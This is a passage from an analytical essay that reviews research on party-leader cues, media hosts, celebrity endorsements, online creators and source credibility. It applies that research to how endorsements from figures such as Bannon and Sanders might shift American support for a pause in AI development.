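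If Republicans turn against a pause after learning that Trump opposes it, either model could explain the change. Researchers can tell the models apart by also giving people an argument for a pause. In an influential version of the identity model, loyalty distorts people's reasoning, so Republicans who know Trump's position should discount the argument. If they instead treat his position as one more piece of evidence, the argument should move them as much as it would if they didn't know his position.

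The invented figures below show the difference. They are Republicans' average support for a pause on a 1-to-7 scale, assuming that an argument for a pause raises support by 0.3 points and learning that Trump opposes one lowers it by 0.5.

| What respondents see | If the argument keeps its full effect | If loyalty blocks the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The argument | 4.8 | 4.8 |
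| Trump's opposition | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The researcher calculates

(both − Trump's opposition alone) − (argument alone − nothing).

This is zero if the argument keeps its full effect and −0.3 if loyalty blocks it completely. Even if the argument keeps its full effect, Republicans who see both are less favourable than those who see neither (4.3 against 4.5). A campaigner could easily conclude that the argument had failed, although support would have been lower without it.

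Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, ran this test on 24 issues with 48 messages. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Republicans who had voted for Trump and Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each person gave an opinion on five issues, such as the death penalty or tariffs on Chinese imports. People saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both or neither before answering. For example, some Trump voters read about a Senate report that found waterboarding of suspected terrorists rarely produced reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported the technique.

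Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that party leaders' positions changed their supporters' opinions, often by more than persuasive messages did. But the messages worked about equally well whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with the message. Brailey and Kelly (2024) repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held up under several additional checks, but they didn't run the experiment again on new people.

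The university's press release, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), presents this as evidence that cues work by conveying useful information and not through blind loyalty. That goes a little too far, although the experiment does count strongly against the idea that loyalty makes people ignore arguments. The averages would look exactly the same if people moved half a point towards Trump purely to stay in step with other Republicans and still took good arguments seriously.

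The press release also notes that the experiment was limited because participants learned their leader's position without the justifications that partisan media usually supply. Republicans who hear that Trump opposes restrictions on AI are likely to hear in the same broadcast that a slowdown would help China. Campaigners for a pause would then have to contend with that argument as well as the influence of Trump's position.

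### Whether information weakens a cue

Researchers can also test the effort-saving explanation by telling people more about a policy. If people rely on party cues because they know little about the policy, the added information should make the cues less influential. Getting people to think harder might do the same. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested both in two large experiments. Information about the policy weakened the cues' influence, but effortful thinking by itself did not. Apparently people follow their party more when they have little other information, which thinking harder can't provide.

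Even this doesn't settle which explanation is right. According to a summary by the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder, some people may use policy details to make an informed choice, while others look in them for signs of what their own group believes. A Democrat who learns that a tax falls mostly on the poor might oppose it on principle, or because they realise that Democrats are supposed to oppose it.

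The tax example comes from a real experiment, which the researchers described on an LSE blog in 2019. Democrats would follow their party whether it supported sales taxes or income taxes, but not once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's. Party cues also had less influence on a policy with an obvious ideological direction than on the choice of tax.

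Information doesn't always weaken a leader's influence over supporters. In a national survey experiment, Republicans read that Trump supported a policy out of step with their party's traditions, and Democrats read that Obama supported one out of step with theirs. Both groups followed their leader to a substantial degree, and giving them compelling reasons to oppose the policy did little to change that. When members of Congress from the leader's own party opposed him, Obama lost some of his influence over Democrats, but Trump lost none over Republicans.

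These results are hard to fully reconcile. The strength of the effect in Tappin and McKay's experiments varied by issue, which may partly explain the differences. The content of the information also matters. Sales taxes fall hardest on the poor, which is a simple fact with a clear implication for a Democrat. There is no comparable fact about an AI pause, because experts disagree about whether a pause would make AI safer.

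### How far supporters follow, and for how long

Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used his actual statements of both kinds to test whether Republicans followed him or stuck to conservative principles. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him, even when he took a liberal position.

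Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideology does. The finding about strong Republicans fits that well. But people who know little about politics also have the most to gain from a shortcut, so they could equally have followed Trump to save effort. The most useful result for a campaign is that Trump could sway opinion on a policy even when the policy was conservative. A host who persuades conservatives that a pause is the conservative position may still lose them if Trump says otherwise.

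Tappin and Hewitt measured the size of the effect and how quickly it faded. On 14 January 2021 they showed American adults where Trump and Obama stood on five issues, including foreign aid and whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. People moved towards their own side's leader by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, among the 773 who completed both surveys, about half of the effect remained, though the share could plausibly have been anywhere from 10% to 84%.

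The cue's effect lasted at least as well among respondents who gave no opinion in the first survey, so people weren't simply remembering and repeating their earlier answers. Tappin and Hewitt cite an experiment by the political scientist Alexander Coppock in which a smaller initial effect had disappeared after ten days.

A commentator could probably not achieve even a half-point effect. Tappin and Hewitt deliberately chose issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. They also showed everyone in the treatment group both leaders' positions, so the half-point effect combines attraction to one leader with dislike of the other. A Republican who hears only that Bannon wants a pause hears neither a president endorse it nor a prominent Democrat oppose it.

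An experiment on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may be a closer guide to AI because it also concerns an unfamiliar technology. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* compares messengers from the respondent's own party with messengers from the other party. On a scale from 0 to 10, a messenger from their own party raised Republicans' support from 3.48 to 3.85 and Democrats' from 5.54 to 5.95. Trust in the messenger rose much more, by 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats, which suggests that people can trust a messenger without accepting the policy.

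The result also shows that existing opinion limits how much a cue can change people's views. The two parties were about 2 points apart, and changing the messenger moved each by only 0.4 points. Republicans stayed in the lower half of the scale even when they heard from a messenger they trusted more, and Democrats stayed slightly above the middle.

### Endorsements that drove people away

In October 2018, 1,000 American adults answered questions about automatic voter registration, under which a state registers eligible citizens when they deal with an agency such as the one that issues driving licences. Republican and Democratic states had both adopted it, and many people knew little about it. Everyone read a short description of the policy. Each of four groups also read that a different set of people supported it: Democratic leaders, Republican leaders, leaders of both parties or election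 administrators. A fifth group read only the description.

Learning that Democratic leaders supported the policy lowered people's expectations of fair and legitimate elections by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the fall, while Democrats hardly responded. Republican leaders' support did not make Republicans noticeably more optimistic, and support from both parties did not help either.

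The experiment had about 200 people in each group, and fewer once the researchers divided them by party, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also asked people what they expected the policy to do, not whether they supported it. Still, the results give reason to doubt that putting Bannon and Sanders on the same stage will reassure both their audiences, since some Republicans may notice mainly Sanders.

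Baxter-King and colleagues, working with doctors and public health officials, ran ten much larger experiments on Covid vaccines and masks between October 2020 and the end of 2022, with 85,191 survey responses. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they asked 14,946 adults how likely they would be to get a safe and effective one. Most also read that a particular person or organisation had endorsed the vaccine. About two-thirds of those who read of no endorsement said they would probably get it.

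Adding Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 points, or probably between 4 and 14 points allowing for chance error. Democrats became less willing, while strong Republicans became more willing, which fits the success of Trump's vaccine video on Fox News. An endorsement can therefore persuade a campaign's target audience but reduce support in the population as a whole.

An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When people read that both Fauci and Trump had endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared.

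Six months later the researchers tried again with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated. Biden's endorsement lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and Obama's by 10.9, and no endorser clearly raised them. Surprisingly, the two Democratic presidents' endorsements didn't raise intentions even among Democrats. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had only weak ties to their party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

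Both models of party cues can explain how Democrats reacted to Trump. They may have wanted to distance themselves from him, or they may have reasoned that a fast-tracked vaccine promoted by a president weeks before an election might be less safe than described in the question. Baxter-King and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show which explanation is right.

### How guidance and information compared

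The other eight experiments tested official guidance, vaccine requirements and factual information. In a guidance experiment in June 2021, the researchers asked 30,857 people for their views on who should wear masks indoors. For half of them, the researchers added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of the answers, referring to the US government's public health agency. The table compares the main results with those for endorsements.

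| Message | Who received it | Change in points | Clear party difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses vaccine | All adults, October 2020 | −9.2 | Yes |
| Fauci endorses vaccine | All adults, October 2020 | +5.5 | No |
| Biden endorses vaccine | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | −9.7 | No |
| Obama endorses vaccine | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | −10.9 | No |
| CDC says only the unvaccinated need masks | All adults, June 2021 | +6.0 | No |
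| CDC says everyone needs masks | All adults, September 2021 | +1.5 | No |
| Details of how contagious the Delta variant is | Unvaccinated adults, September 2021 | −1.0 and +1.6, neither significant | No |
| Winter surge and booster information | Vaccinated adults without a booster, late 2022 | +8.3 | No |
| The same, about boosters for children | Parents of vaccinated children, late 2022 | +16.2 | No |
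| The same, about vaccines for children | Parents of unvaccinated children, late 2022 | +5.7, not significant | No |

Vaccine requirements made unvaccinated people slightly more willing to get vaccinated for a restaurant meal, a sports match or a trip, but not for a concert.

Guidance and information look clearly better than endorsements, since they never significantly reduced the behaviour they were meant to encourage and did not set the parties against each other. But they often had no effect, particularly on people who had already turned down a vaccine for months. The largest gains were among parents who had vaccinated their children and were deciding about a booster. These parents already accepted vaccines, so getting a booster meant repeating a choice they had made before.

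The results described as "no clear party difference" also vary in precision. Baxter-King and colleagues could rule out a gap of more than 5 points between Democrats' and Republicans' responses in the two mask experiments, but in two of the five information experiments they couldn't rule out even a 10-point gap.

The comparison is also weak evidence for choosing between a famous endorser and a factual leaflet, because the researchers didn't test the two against each other on the same people at the same time. The endorsements gave only names, while the successful booster message gave reasons and cited doctors, researchers and the CDC, so it was partly an endorsement itself, by people outside electoral politics. Bannon could also offer more than his name, since he has a podcast on which to explain himself at length. The experiments show that a politician's name can reduce support, so a campaign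 should test the name separately before paying to advertise it.

Every outcome was self-reported and concerned vaccines or masks, which affected respondents personally. Supporting an AI pause in a survey requires nothing of the respondent, which could make opinion on a pause easier to shift but the shift less meaningful.

### Applying this to an AI pause

Together, these experiments suggest that a cue will have a large effect if the audience sees the source as on its side, has no firm view of the issue, does not already largely agree with the source's position and hears no stronger cue against it. An endorsement of an AI pause meets some of these conditions much better than others.

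Bannon is plausibly on the same side as many Republicans, and Sanders as many Democrats. But neither leads a party, and each may repel the other's supporters. If Democrats react to Bannon even somewhat as they did to Trump's vaccine endorsement, his backing could reduce their support for an AI pause. His effect might be smaller than Trump's because fewer Democrats have strong feelings about him. No experiment described here tests the effect of Bannon's endorsement.

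The condition that people have no firm view seems to hold quite well. Support for a temporary ban fell sharply once the AI Policy Institute offered voters guardrails as the alternative, so much of that support can't have been strong. A pause also has no obvious place on the left or the right, much like the choice between sales and income taxes. And few voters treat AI as a top issue, which should leave them more open to influence. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, a study based on two interviews with each participant, found that cues move people less on issues they consider important, especially when the cue departs from what their party normally stands for. If a campaign made Republicans care more about AI, Trump's opinion of it could therefore influence them less.

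For now, Trump's opinion counts for a lot, and a Republican who hears Bannon ask for restrictions has probably also heard that Trump disagrees. Some Republican lawmakers take the risks seriously, but in the experiment described above, Republican respondents kept following Trump when he and members of Congress from his party disagreed. As president, Trump can also repeat his position more easily than almost anyone, which gives him an advantage if a cue loses half its effect in three days.

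Bannon's arguments are more likely to persuade Republicans than his endorsement is. If Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's result applies to an AI pause, a good case for one will still shift the views of Republicans who know that Trump opposes it. They may end up less favourable to a pause than before either man spoke, as in the invented figures above, but more favourable than if they had heard only Trump.

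Democrats hear fewer conflicting cues. Sanders and Warren have both called for a pause, and Trump's hostility to the idea may make Democrats more supportive of it. His posts in September quite possibly raised support for a pause among Democrats while lowering it among Republicans, which would leave national support roughly unchanged.

How much an endorsement can shift public opinion depends partly on how many people already agree with it. In Verasight's poll, 67% supported a temporary pause. If an endorsement persuaded one in ten of the remaining 33%, support would rise by 3.3 percentage points. An equally persuasive statement against a pause would win over one in ten of the 67% and lower support by 6.7 points. The people who don't yet support a pause may also be unusually hard to persuade. Those who still oppose one after the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's essay may be more like the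 people who were still unvaccinated in spring 2021 than like the general public in October 2020.

Endorsements have far more room to increase support for a ban when the alternative is regulatory guardrails, because only 21% of voters preferred the ban in that case. An endorsement that explained why guardrails weren't enough could persuade many more people than one that only said AI is dangerous, because most of the audience already believes that.

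Trump's own endorsement would be the most likely to change Republican opinion. Republicans followed him in a liberal direction in Barber and Pope's experiment, and Afrouzi and colleagues found that a president's identity adds most to his message's influence when he contradicts his party's usual position. If he announced that AI companies had to stop, many Republicans would probably come to agree, and some Democrats who now support a pause might begin to doubt it.

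## What hosts, celebrities and online creators do to their audiences' views

Most regular listeners to *War Room* may well want AI companies restrained, but that wouldn't show that Bannon persuaded them, because people choose hosts they already agree with. A conservative who distrusts Silicon Valley has more reason to tune in than one who admires it. To measure a host's effect on an audience, researchers need cases where something other than people's opinions determines who listens.

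It is hard to get people to switch away from their favourite programmes. In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2023) offered people large rewards for learning objective facts, but people of all political leanings still chose opinion programmes over straight news. The political scientist David Broockman, quoted by PolitiFact, argues that partisan media has power partly "because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

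The studies that come closest to solving the problem concern a virus, presidential elections and progressive causes. None of them is about AI.

### Two Fox News hosts at the start of the pandemic

In early 2020 the hosts of the two most popular cable news shows in the United States, both on Fox News, disagreed about the coronavirus. Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, used this disagreement to study the hosts' influence. Tucker Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February. Sean Hannity at first dismissed the danger and, by their account, gradually adjusted his position from late February. They found that areas that watched more of Hannity relative to Carlson had more Covid cases and deaths early in the pandemic.

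Hannity and Carlson were both conservatives on Fox, so comparing their viewers avoids the large differences between Fox viewers and everyone else. But Hannity's viewers could still have been older than Carlson's, or have lived where the virus arrived sooner. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* adjusts for the differences that could be measured, then uses sunset times as a second method. More people watch television after dark, and the two shows aired at different hours, so the local sunset time shifts an area's viewing towards one host or the other, regardless of residents' views about viruses. This method also linked exposure to Hannity with more cases and deaths.

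The method would mislead if sunset affected infections in some other way, such as by changing how people spend their evenings. It is somewhat reassuring that the gap in cases between the two kinds of area began to close in mid-March, after Hannity had changed his tone. His viewers' ages and locations would not have changed so suddenly, so what he told them is a more likely explanation.

The deaths don't measure how many viewers changed their minds, because one careless person can infect several others. A host who sways a small share of the audience can therefore cause a much larger difference in cases. Opinions about AI may also spread through conversation, but nothing suggests that they multiply like a virus.

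Two hosts with similar politics left their audiences with different ideas of how serious a new danger was, which is the useful finding for campaigners. Fox's Will Cain made a comparable change on AI between September and November 2026, and if his viewers followed him, more of them now think AI is dangerous. But viewers worried about AI have no response as obvious as staying at home was in March 2020.

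### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Broockman and Joshua Kalla dealt with self-selection by paying people to change channels. They recruited registered voters who watched at least 500 minutes of Fox News a month and less than 30 minutes of CNN, as Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reported. Participants said they watched 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers offered 304 of the 763 participants $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020 and left the other 459 alone. They used regular quizzes to check that the paid group was watching, and that group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

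The published article, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), reports both effects named in its title, but the changes in attitude were small. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives these changes in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Opinions of Trump fell by about 0.07 standard deviations. Views on the issues in the news moved about 0.05 standard deviations in a liberal direction, a shift that could have been due to chance.

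For comparison, Verasight found 67% support for a temporary AI pause. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer at that level is

√(0.67 × 0.33) = 0.47, or 47 percentage points,

so a shift of 0.07 standard deviations would be worth about 3 points. That is roughly what a month of nearly six hours a week achieved with a hostile audience.

Most participants soon went back to their old viewing, and Broockman told The College Fix that their political beliefs went back too. Truth or Fiction points out that the researchers never told the paid group to stop watching Fox, so the study may understate the effect of a complete switch.

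In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute part of networks' influence to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports or omits information according to whether it helps its side. A host can therefore affect opinion on AI without taking a position on a pause. For example, listeners whose favourite programmes ignored the Hugging Face break-in had one less reason to worry about AI.

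These effects come from a whole channel, with many presenters and hours of news each day. The same is true of the effects in Martin and Yurukoglu's 2017 study, which Chmel and colleagues cite as evidence that Fox News can shape political attitudes and behaviour. A single Fox host presumably has less influence than the whole channel.

### Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama

Winfrey is an entertainer, not a commentator in the sense used here, but her endorsement of Obama in May 2007 is the best-studied case of a single media figure taking a side. In *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes*, Garthwaite and Moore (2012) measured where her fans lived, independently of politics, by using subscriptions and other sales of her magazine in 2005, before she had publicly connected herself with Obama. They compared 2,610 counties in the 2008 Democratic primaries, adjusting for race,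 sex, age, income, education and many other factors.

In states that held ordinary primaries, Obama's vote share was about 0.34 percentage points higher where Winfrey's magazine had 10% higher circulation. Garthwaite and Moore used this relationship to predict each county's result with and without the endorsement, and attributed 1,015,559 votes to Winfrey (95% confidence interval 423,123 to 1,596,995). Obama finished 278,966 votes ahead of Hillary Clinton in the states they studied.

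The obvious objection is that people who buy Winfrey's magazine might have liked Obama anyway. Garthwaite and Moore ran several checks on this:

- Circulation did not predict Obama's vote in the 2004 Illinois Senate primary, though with only 102 counties the estimate was too imprecise to mean much.
- It did not predict how liberal a district's member of Congress was, or how well Democrats did in Senate elections.
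- Adding the sales of two magazines with similar readers, *Self* and *People*, made the link between Winfrey's magazine and Obama's vote stronger.
- After the endorsement, the quarter of large counties with the highest circulation gained about 0.28 more Obama donors a week than the others. The two leading Republicans gained nothing comparable there.

The donation data are the most convincing evidence because they allow a comparison of the same counties before and after she spoke. A county's permanent traits, such as its residents' education, can't explain a change that began in May 2007. The estimate of a million votes is less certain than the finding that she helped. It assumes that the endorsement caused the whole relationship between circulation and votes, and nobody can observe how the primaries would have gone without it.

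Winfrey also seems to have persuaded people to vote. Garthwaite and Moore estimate that she raised turnout by about 2.2 million. That is more than the number of votes they estimate she won for Obama, so some of the extra voters must have chosen somebody else.

People were poor at predicting how endorsements would affect them. In a 2007 Pew poll, 23% of Democrats said Winfrey's support would make them more likely to vote for Obama. By comparison, a million votes was about 3% of the 33.4 million cast. A campaign that asks Republicans whether Bannon's backing makes them more likely to support a pause could overestimate his influence just as badly.

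Winfrey was an unusually promising endorser. Sales of *Anna Karenina* rose from about 12,000 in the 12 weeks before she chose it for her book club to 643,000 in the next 12. She had also never endorsed a candidate before, which matters if Afrouzi and colleagues are right that a trusted speaker adds most when the words are surprising. A study by Chiang and Knight, cited by Garthwaite and Moore, gives this idea some support. It found that a newspaper's endorsement influenced readers when it departed from the paper's usual line.

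Garthwaite and Moore call their estimate a likely upper bound on the effect of a celebrity endorsement, and add that an endorsement may matter most in a primary, where the candidates differ little on policy. When Winfrey endorsed Kamala Harris in 2024, Garthwaite told Northwestern University that the earlier contest had been less about policy than about "who the people were". A pause is a question of policy, so a celebrity's endorsement would seem to matter less.

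The AI Policy Institute's choice between a ban and guardrails seems more like a primary election, because both options could appeal to people worried about AI. An endorser could plausibly sway voters with only a slight preference between the two more easily than she could convert someone who wants no regulation at all.

### Following online creators for months

In 2024, 37% of Americans under 30 regularly got news from social media creators, according to a Pew survey that Chmel and colleagues cite. That August, Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who already used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and randomly chose which creators to recommend to them. Each person in the main groups received five recommendations from one of three pools:

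- **Political creators**, who covered news and politics from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. About 77% of their videos were political.
- **Rarely political creators**, who made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or history. An organisation called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to add about ten factual videos a year on climate, democracy, the economy or health, with a progressive slant but no party message. About 20% of their videos were political.
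- **Non-political creators**, such as comedians and travel enthusiasts, who served as a placebo.

Another group received text messages and emails summarising the initiative's arguments every two weeks, and a control group received nothing. Few people follow strangers on request, so the researchers offered some participants $20 for passing each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. By the end of the year, these participants reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group, or roughly 60 more in all. The results below are for these participants.

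The table shows how far each group moved in a liberal direction, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark differences that the researchers found significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Rarely political vs control | Rarely political vs placebo | Political vs control | Political vs placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, just before the election | 0.05 | 0.15* | 0.03 | 0.12* |
| Policy views, January 2025 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
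| Favourable view of Democrats, just before the election | 0.01 | 0.09* | 0.05 | 0.13* |
| Donations to liberal causes, January 2025 | 0.21* | 0.19* | 0.15* | 0.13* |

The creators clearly changed policy views only in comparison with the placebo group, partly because that group became more conservative. Its members spent more time on social media during the campaign and, Chmel and colleagues suspect, saw content there that was to the right of their own opinions.

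The right comparison depends on what a campaign wants to know. The placebo comparison isolates the effect of the content, because both groups had the same encouragement to scroll. The control comparison shows the effect of persuading people to follow five progressive creators when they would otherwise have followed none, but its estimates for policy views are imprecise. Each quiz group began with only about 360 people, and for the rarely political creators the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.17. That range includes both no effect and an effect larger than any in the CNN study.

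The donations are better evidence than the shifts in attitudes. In January, participants divided $100 among charities and campaign groups, knowing that the researchers would pay out 50 randomly selected choices. In the control group, 61% gave something to a liberal cause. The rarely political creators raised that share by 13 percentage points and the political ones by 8. This result and a gain in political knowledge held up best when the researchers corrected for making 94 comparisons. They put the chance of a false positive at up to 30% for the shifts in attitudes.

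Followers of the political creators were also about 6 percentage points more likely than the placebo group to report voting for Harris, but only about 3 points more likely than the control group. Chmel and colleagues interpret this cautiously because they found no similar difference in votes for Congress. They also found no effect on turnout, protest or other participation.

The study has four limitations as evidence about Bannon. The creators were all progressive, the participants were young, and some of the researchers managed the initiative that paid the creators, though they had no access to the data. The limitation most relevant to *War Room* is that the experiment tests short videos, not hours of talk. The researchers also recommended some podcasters and other makers of long programmes, but only 39% of people asked to hear more about them and hardly anybody watched.

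Chmel and colleagues cite a shorter, month-long field experiment with college students by Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025), in which following creators did not change attitudes.

### The bond with a host

Regular listeners often feel that they know a host. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship, a lasting emotional attachment to a media figure who doesn't know that the listener exists. Creators encourage it by talking straight to the camera, telling stories about their own lives, and answering comments and questions, so that a broadcast resembles a conversation. In theory, attached listeners check the host's claims less carefully, as they might a friend's.

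Such attachments can form quickly. By the end of the creators experiment, participants felt "very" or "extremely" connected to about a quarter of the creators they had been paid to start following a few months earlier. The political effects were larger among people who felt more connected to their creators and trusted them more.

That doesn't prove that feeling a bond with a creator makes people easier to persuade. The researchers asked about the bond after people had watched the videos, and someone who comes to agree with a creator may like her more as a result. Chmel and colleagues tried to address this by predicting who would feel connected from people's characteristics at the start. The pattern was similar but less certain. A proper test would have to randomise the attachment itself, perhaps by having one group get to know a host for months before she first mentions the issue, while another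 group meets her that day.

The text messages offer a partial test of whether the messenger matters, since they covered the same issues without a creator. The rarely political creators increased liberal donations more than the messages did. Before the election, neither kind of creator had clearly changed policy views more than the messages had. Even the difference in donations may be due to attention rather than the messenger, because a text message is easier to ignore than a video with a $20 quiz attached.

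In January, participants rated the creators who rarely discussed politics 0.29 points more trustworthy on a five-point scale than the political ones. Chmel and colleagues conclude that these creators were more persuasive per political video, because they achieved similar results with about a quarter as much political content. This reasoning is sound for donations, but for policy views it involves dividing one very uncertain number by another, so a campaign shouldn't base its budget on that result.

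If they are right, a cookery presenter who mentions AI twice a year might win more support for a pause than a commentator who discusses it daily, but she would also risk losing loyal followers. Chmel and colleagues cite Kim and York (2025), who tracked frequent commenters on Instagram influencers' pages. These loyal followers drifted away when the influencers suddenly became political over the conflict between Israel and Hamas.

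### One endorsement or months of coverage

Bannon signed once, but *War Room* is on the air all year, so evidence about the effect of a signature is weak evidence about the effect of a show, and vice versa. Of the cases above, only Winfrey's endorsement resembles a signature, though the press repeated it for months before anyone voted. Hannity and Carlson discussed the virus night after night, and the CNN viewers and creators' followers were exposed for weeks or months.

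The 6-point effect assumed earlier for Dana Holt, the imaginary radio host, looks generous compared with these results. When Chmel and colleagues combined all their measures of political position, including donations, they found that following progressive creators had moved people by about 0.1 standard deviations by January. That equals 4.7 points on a question with 67% support, and it took about 60 videos. One clip of Holt might have as large an effect in a survey taken minutes later, but an effect that large would be surprising a month later.

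A host's main advantage may be that her audience keeps coming back. The Fox viewers returned to Fox when the payments stopped, but after the last quiz many of the creators' followers kept watching several videos a week. People who enjoy a programme choose to hear its host repeatedly. A campaign can't match that repetition cheaply with advertisements, because it has to buy every showing.

Repetition ought to help most with salience, which is low for AI. But in their experiment with creators, Chmel and colleagues found no significant change in which issues participants considered most important, even among those who had watched political creators for months.

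It wasn't a hard test of the idea, however, because the creators covered many subjects. None of the initiative's four topics appeared in more than about 7% of videos by the creators who were rarely political. A host who opened every programme with AI would give listeners a much stronger signal. The Hannity and Carlson study suggests that this can work, because the two men differed mainly over how seriously to take a single threat. But that threat was filling hospitals within weeks, and a host warning about superintelligence has no such confirmation.

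### How far this applies to an AI pause

A reasonable guess from these studies is that months of sympathetic coverage by a host could raise support for a pause by a few points among people who weren't already regular listeners. The change wouldn't show up in ordinary national polls, because most people never hear the host. A single endorsement by a commentator would probably have a smaller effect.

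Chmel and colleagues argue that their estimates may understate creators' influence on real followers, who choose their creators and presumably feel closer to them. The estimates could just as plausibly be too high for a commentator with a settled audience. In the experiment, creators had somewhat more influence on participants whose earlier views were more conservative, meaning those who disagreed with them. Bannon's regular listeners have heard his case against the AI companies many times, and he has probably already persuaded those he could.

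That makes new audiences more useful to a campaign than loyal ones. A host who has never discussed AI, or who used to defend the industry, has listeners who haven't yet heard the argument from someone they trust. An endorsement from such a host would also be surprising, as Winfrey's was. A call for a pause from Shapiro would test commentators' influence better than another speech by Bannon.

By autumn 2024 most Americans had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, but the creators still had some effect. Views on an AI pause are less settled, so a host might shift them more easily, though listeners give up less by answering a survey than by voting or donating.

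Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the creators experiment with AI as the subject and thousands of people in each group. One group would receive the same arguments without the host.

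## Which messengers people believe about AI

A source's credibility depends on whether people think it knows the subject and whether they think it honestly says what it believes. People may accept that an AI company's chief executive understands AI but doubt that the executive is being honest about it. A radio host's loyal listeners may feel close to her and trust her to say what she thinks, yet doubt that she understands AI.

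Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, surveyed history students at Yale University for their opinions on several topics. Five days later, in what seemed to be an unrelated exercise, the students read identical articles on those topics attributed to different sources. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* as its source. About 94% of students considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

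Across four topics, the share of readings that moved a student's opinion towards the article, minus the share that moved it away, was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Students answered factual questions about the articles equally well in both cases, so distrust made them less likely to accept the content but didn't stop them from taking it in.

One of the distrusted sources was a widely syndicated right-wing newspaper columnist whom Hovland and Weiss did not name. An article about the steel shortage produced a net change of −3.8% when attributed to the columnist and 22.9% when attributed to an official planning bulletin. Only 26 students read the columnist's version and 35 the bulletin's, and the columnist's own readers might have responded quite differently.

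The students rated sources only for trustworthiness, so the experiment can't show how much a source's knowledge matters apart from trust. Few students trusted a film-gossip columnist, but an article about the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under her name than under *Fortune* magazine's (16.7% against 12.9%). They may have thought she knew about films, or the difference may have been chance.

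Four weeks later, the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Their net effect had fallen to about 12%, while the distrusted sources' had risen to 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people gradually stop connecting an argument with its source, and so stop rejecting it because of who made it. They expected an exception when a source and a position are so closely associated that one brings the other to mind, as may be true of Bernie Sanders and an AI pause. This part of the experiment included 61 students, but it suggests that a messenger's advantage may fade before a campaign needs it.

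### Why speaking against one's own interest should help

A warning tells a listener more if the speaker would have been unlikely to give it without good reason. In probability terms,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't).

Both judgments affect the ratio. A knowledgeable speaker's beliefs depend on the facts, and an honest speaker says what she believes. If she lacks either knowledge or honesty, she would be about as likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, so the listener learns little from it.

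The invented figures below are for a listener who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous.

| Speaker, as the listener sees them | Would warn if danger is real | Would warn if it isn't | Listener's 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who profits from alarm | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| Pro-industry host who knows little about AI | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| Scientist whom a campaign hired to warn | 95% | 80% | 34% |
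| Independent scientist | 60% | 10% | 72% |

The host is more persuasive than the executive, despite knowing less, because the listener didn't expect her to say it. The table describes what a careful listener ought to conclude, and real listeners may be less careful. Afrouzi and colleagues' findings about presidents who departed from their party's line fit the idea that unexpected messages are more persuasive, though the findings concern immigration.

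### An executive, a conservative host and a campaign's scientist

Many people think AI executives could gain from warning about AI, even though they seem to be speaking against their own interests. Rules written around their companies' methods might keep out competitors, and describing a product as powerful enough to threaten humanity might attract investors.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that this suspicion is common. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, 43% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were genuine attempts to protect the public. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic. Anthropic was in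 a public dispute with the Trump administration at the time, which may have widened the gap.

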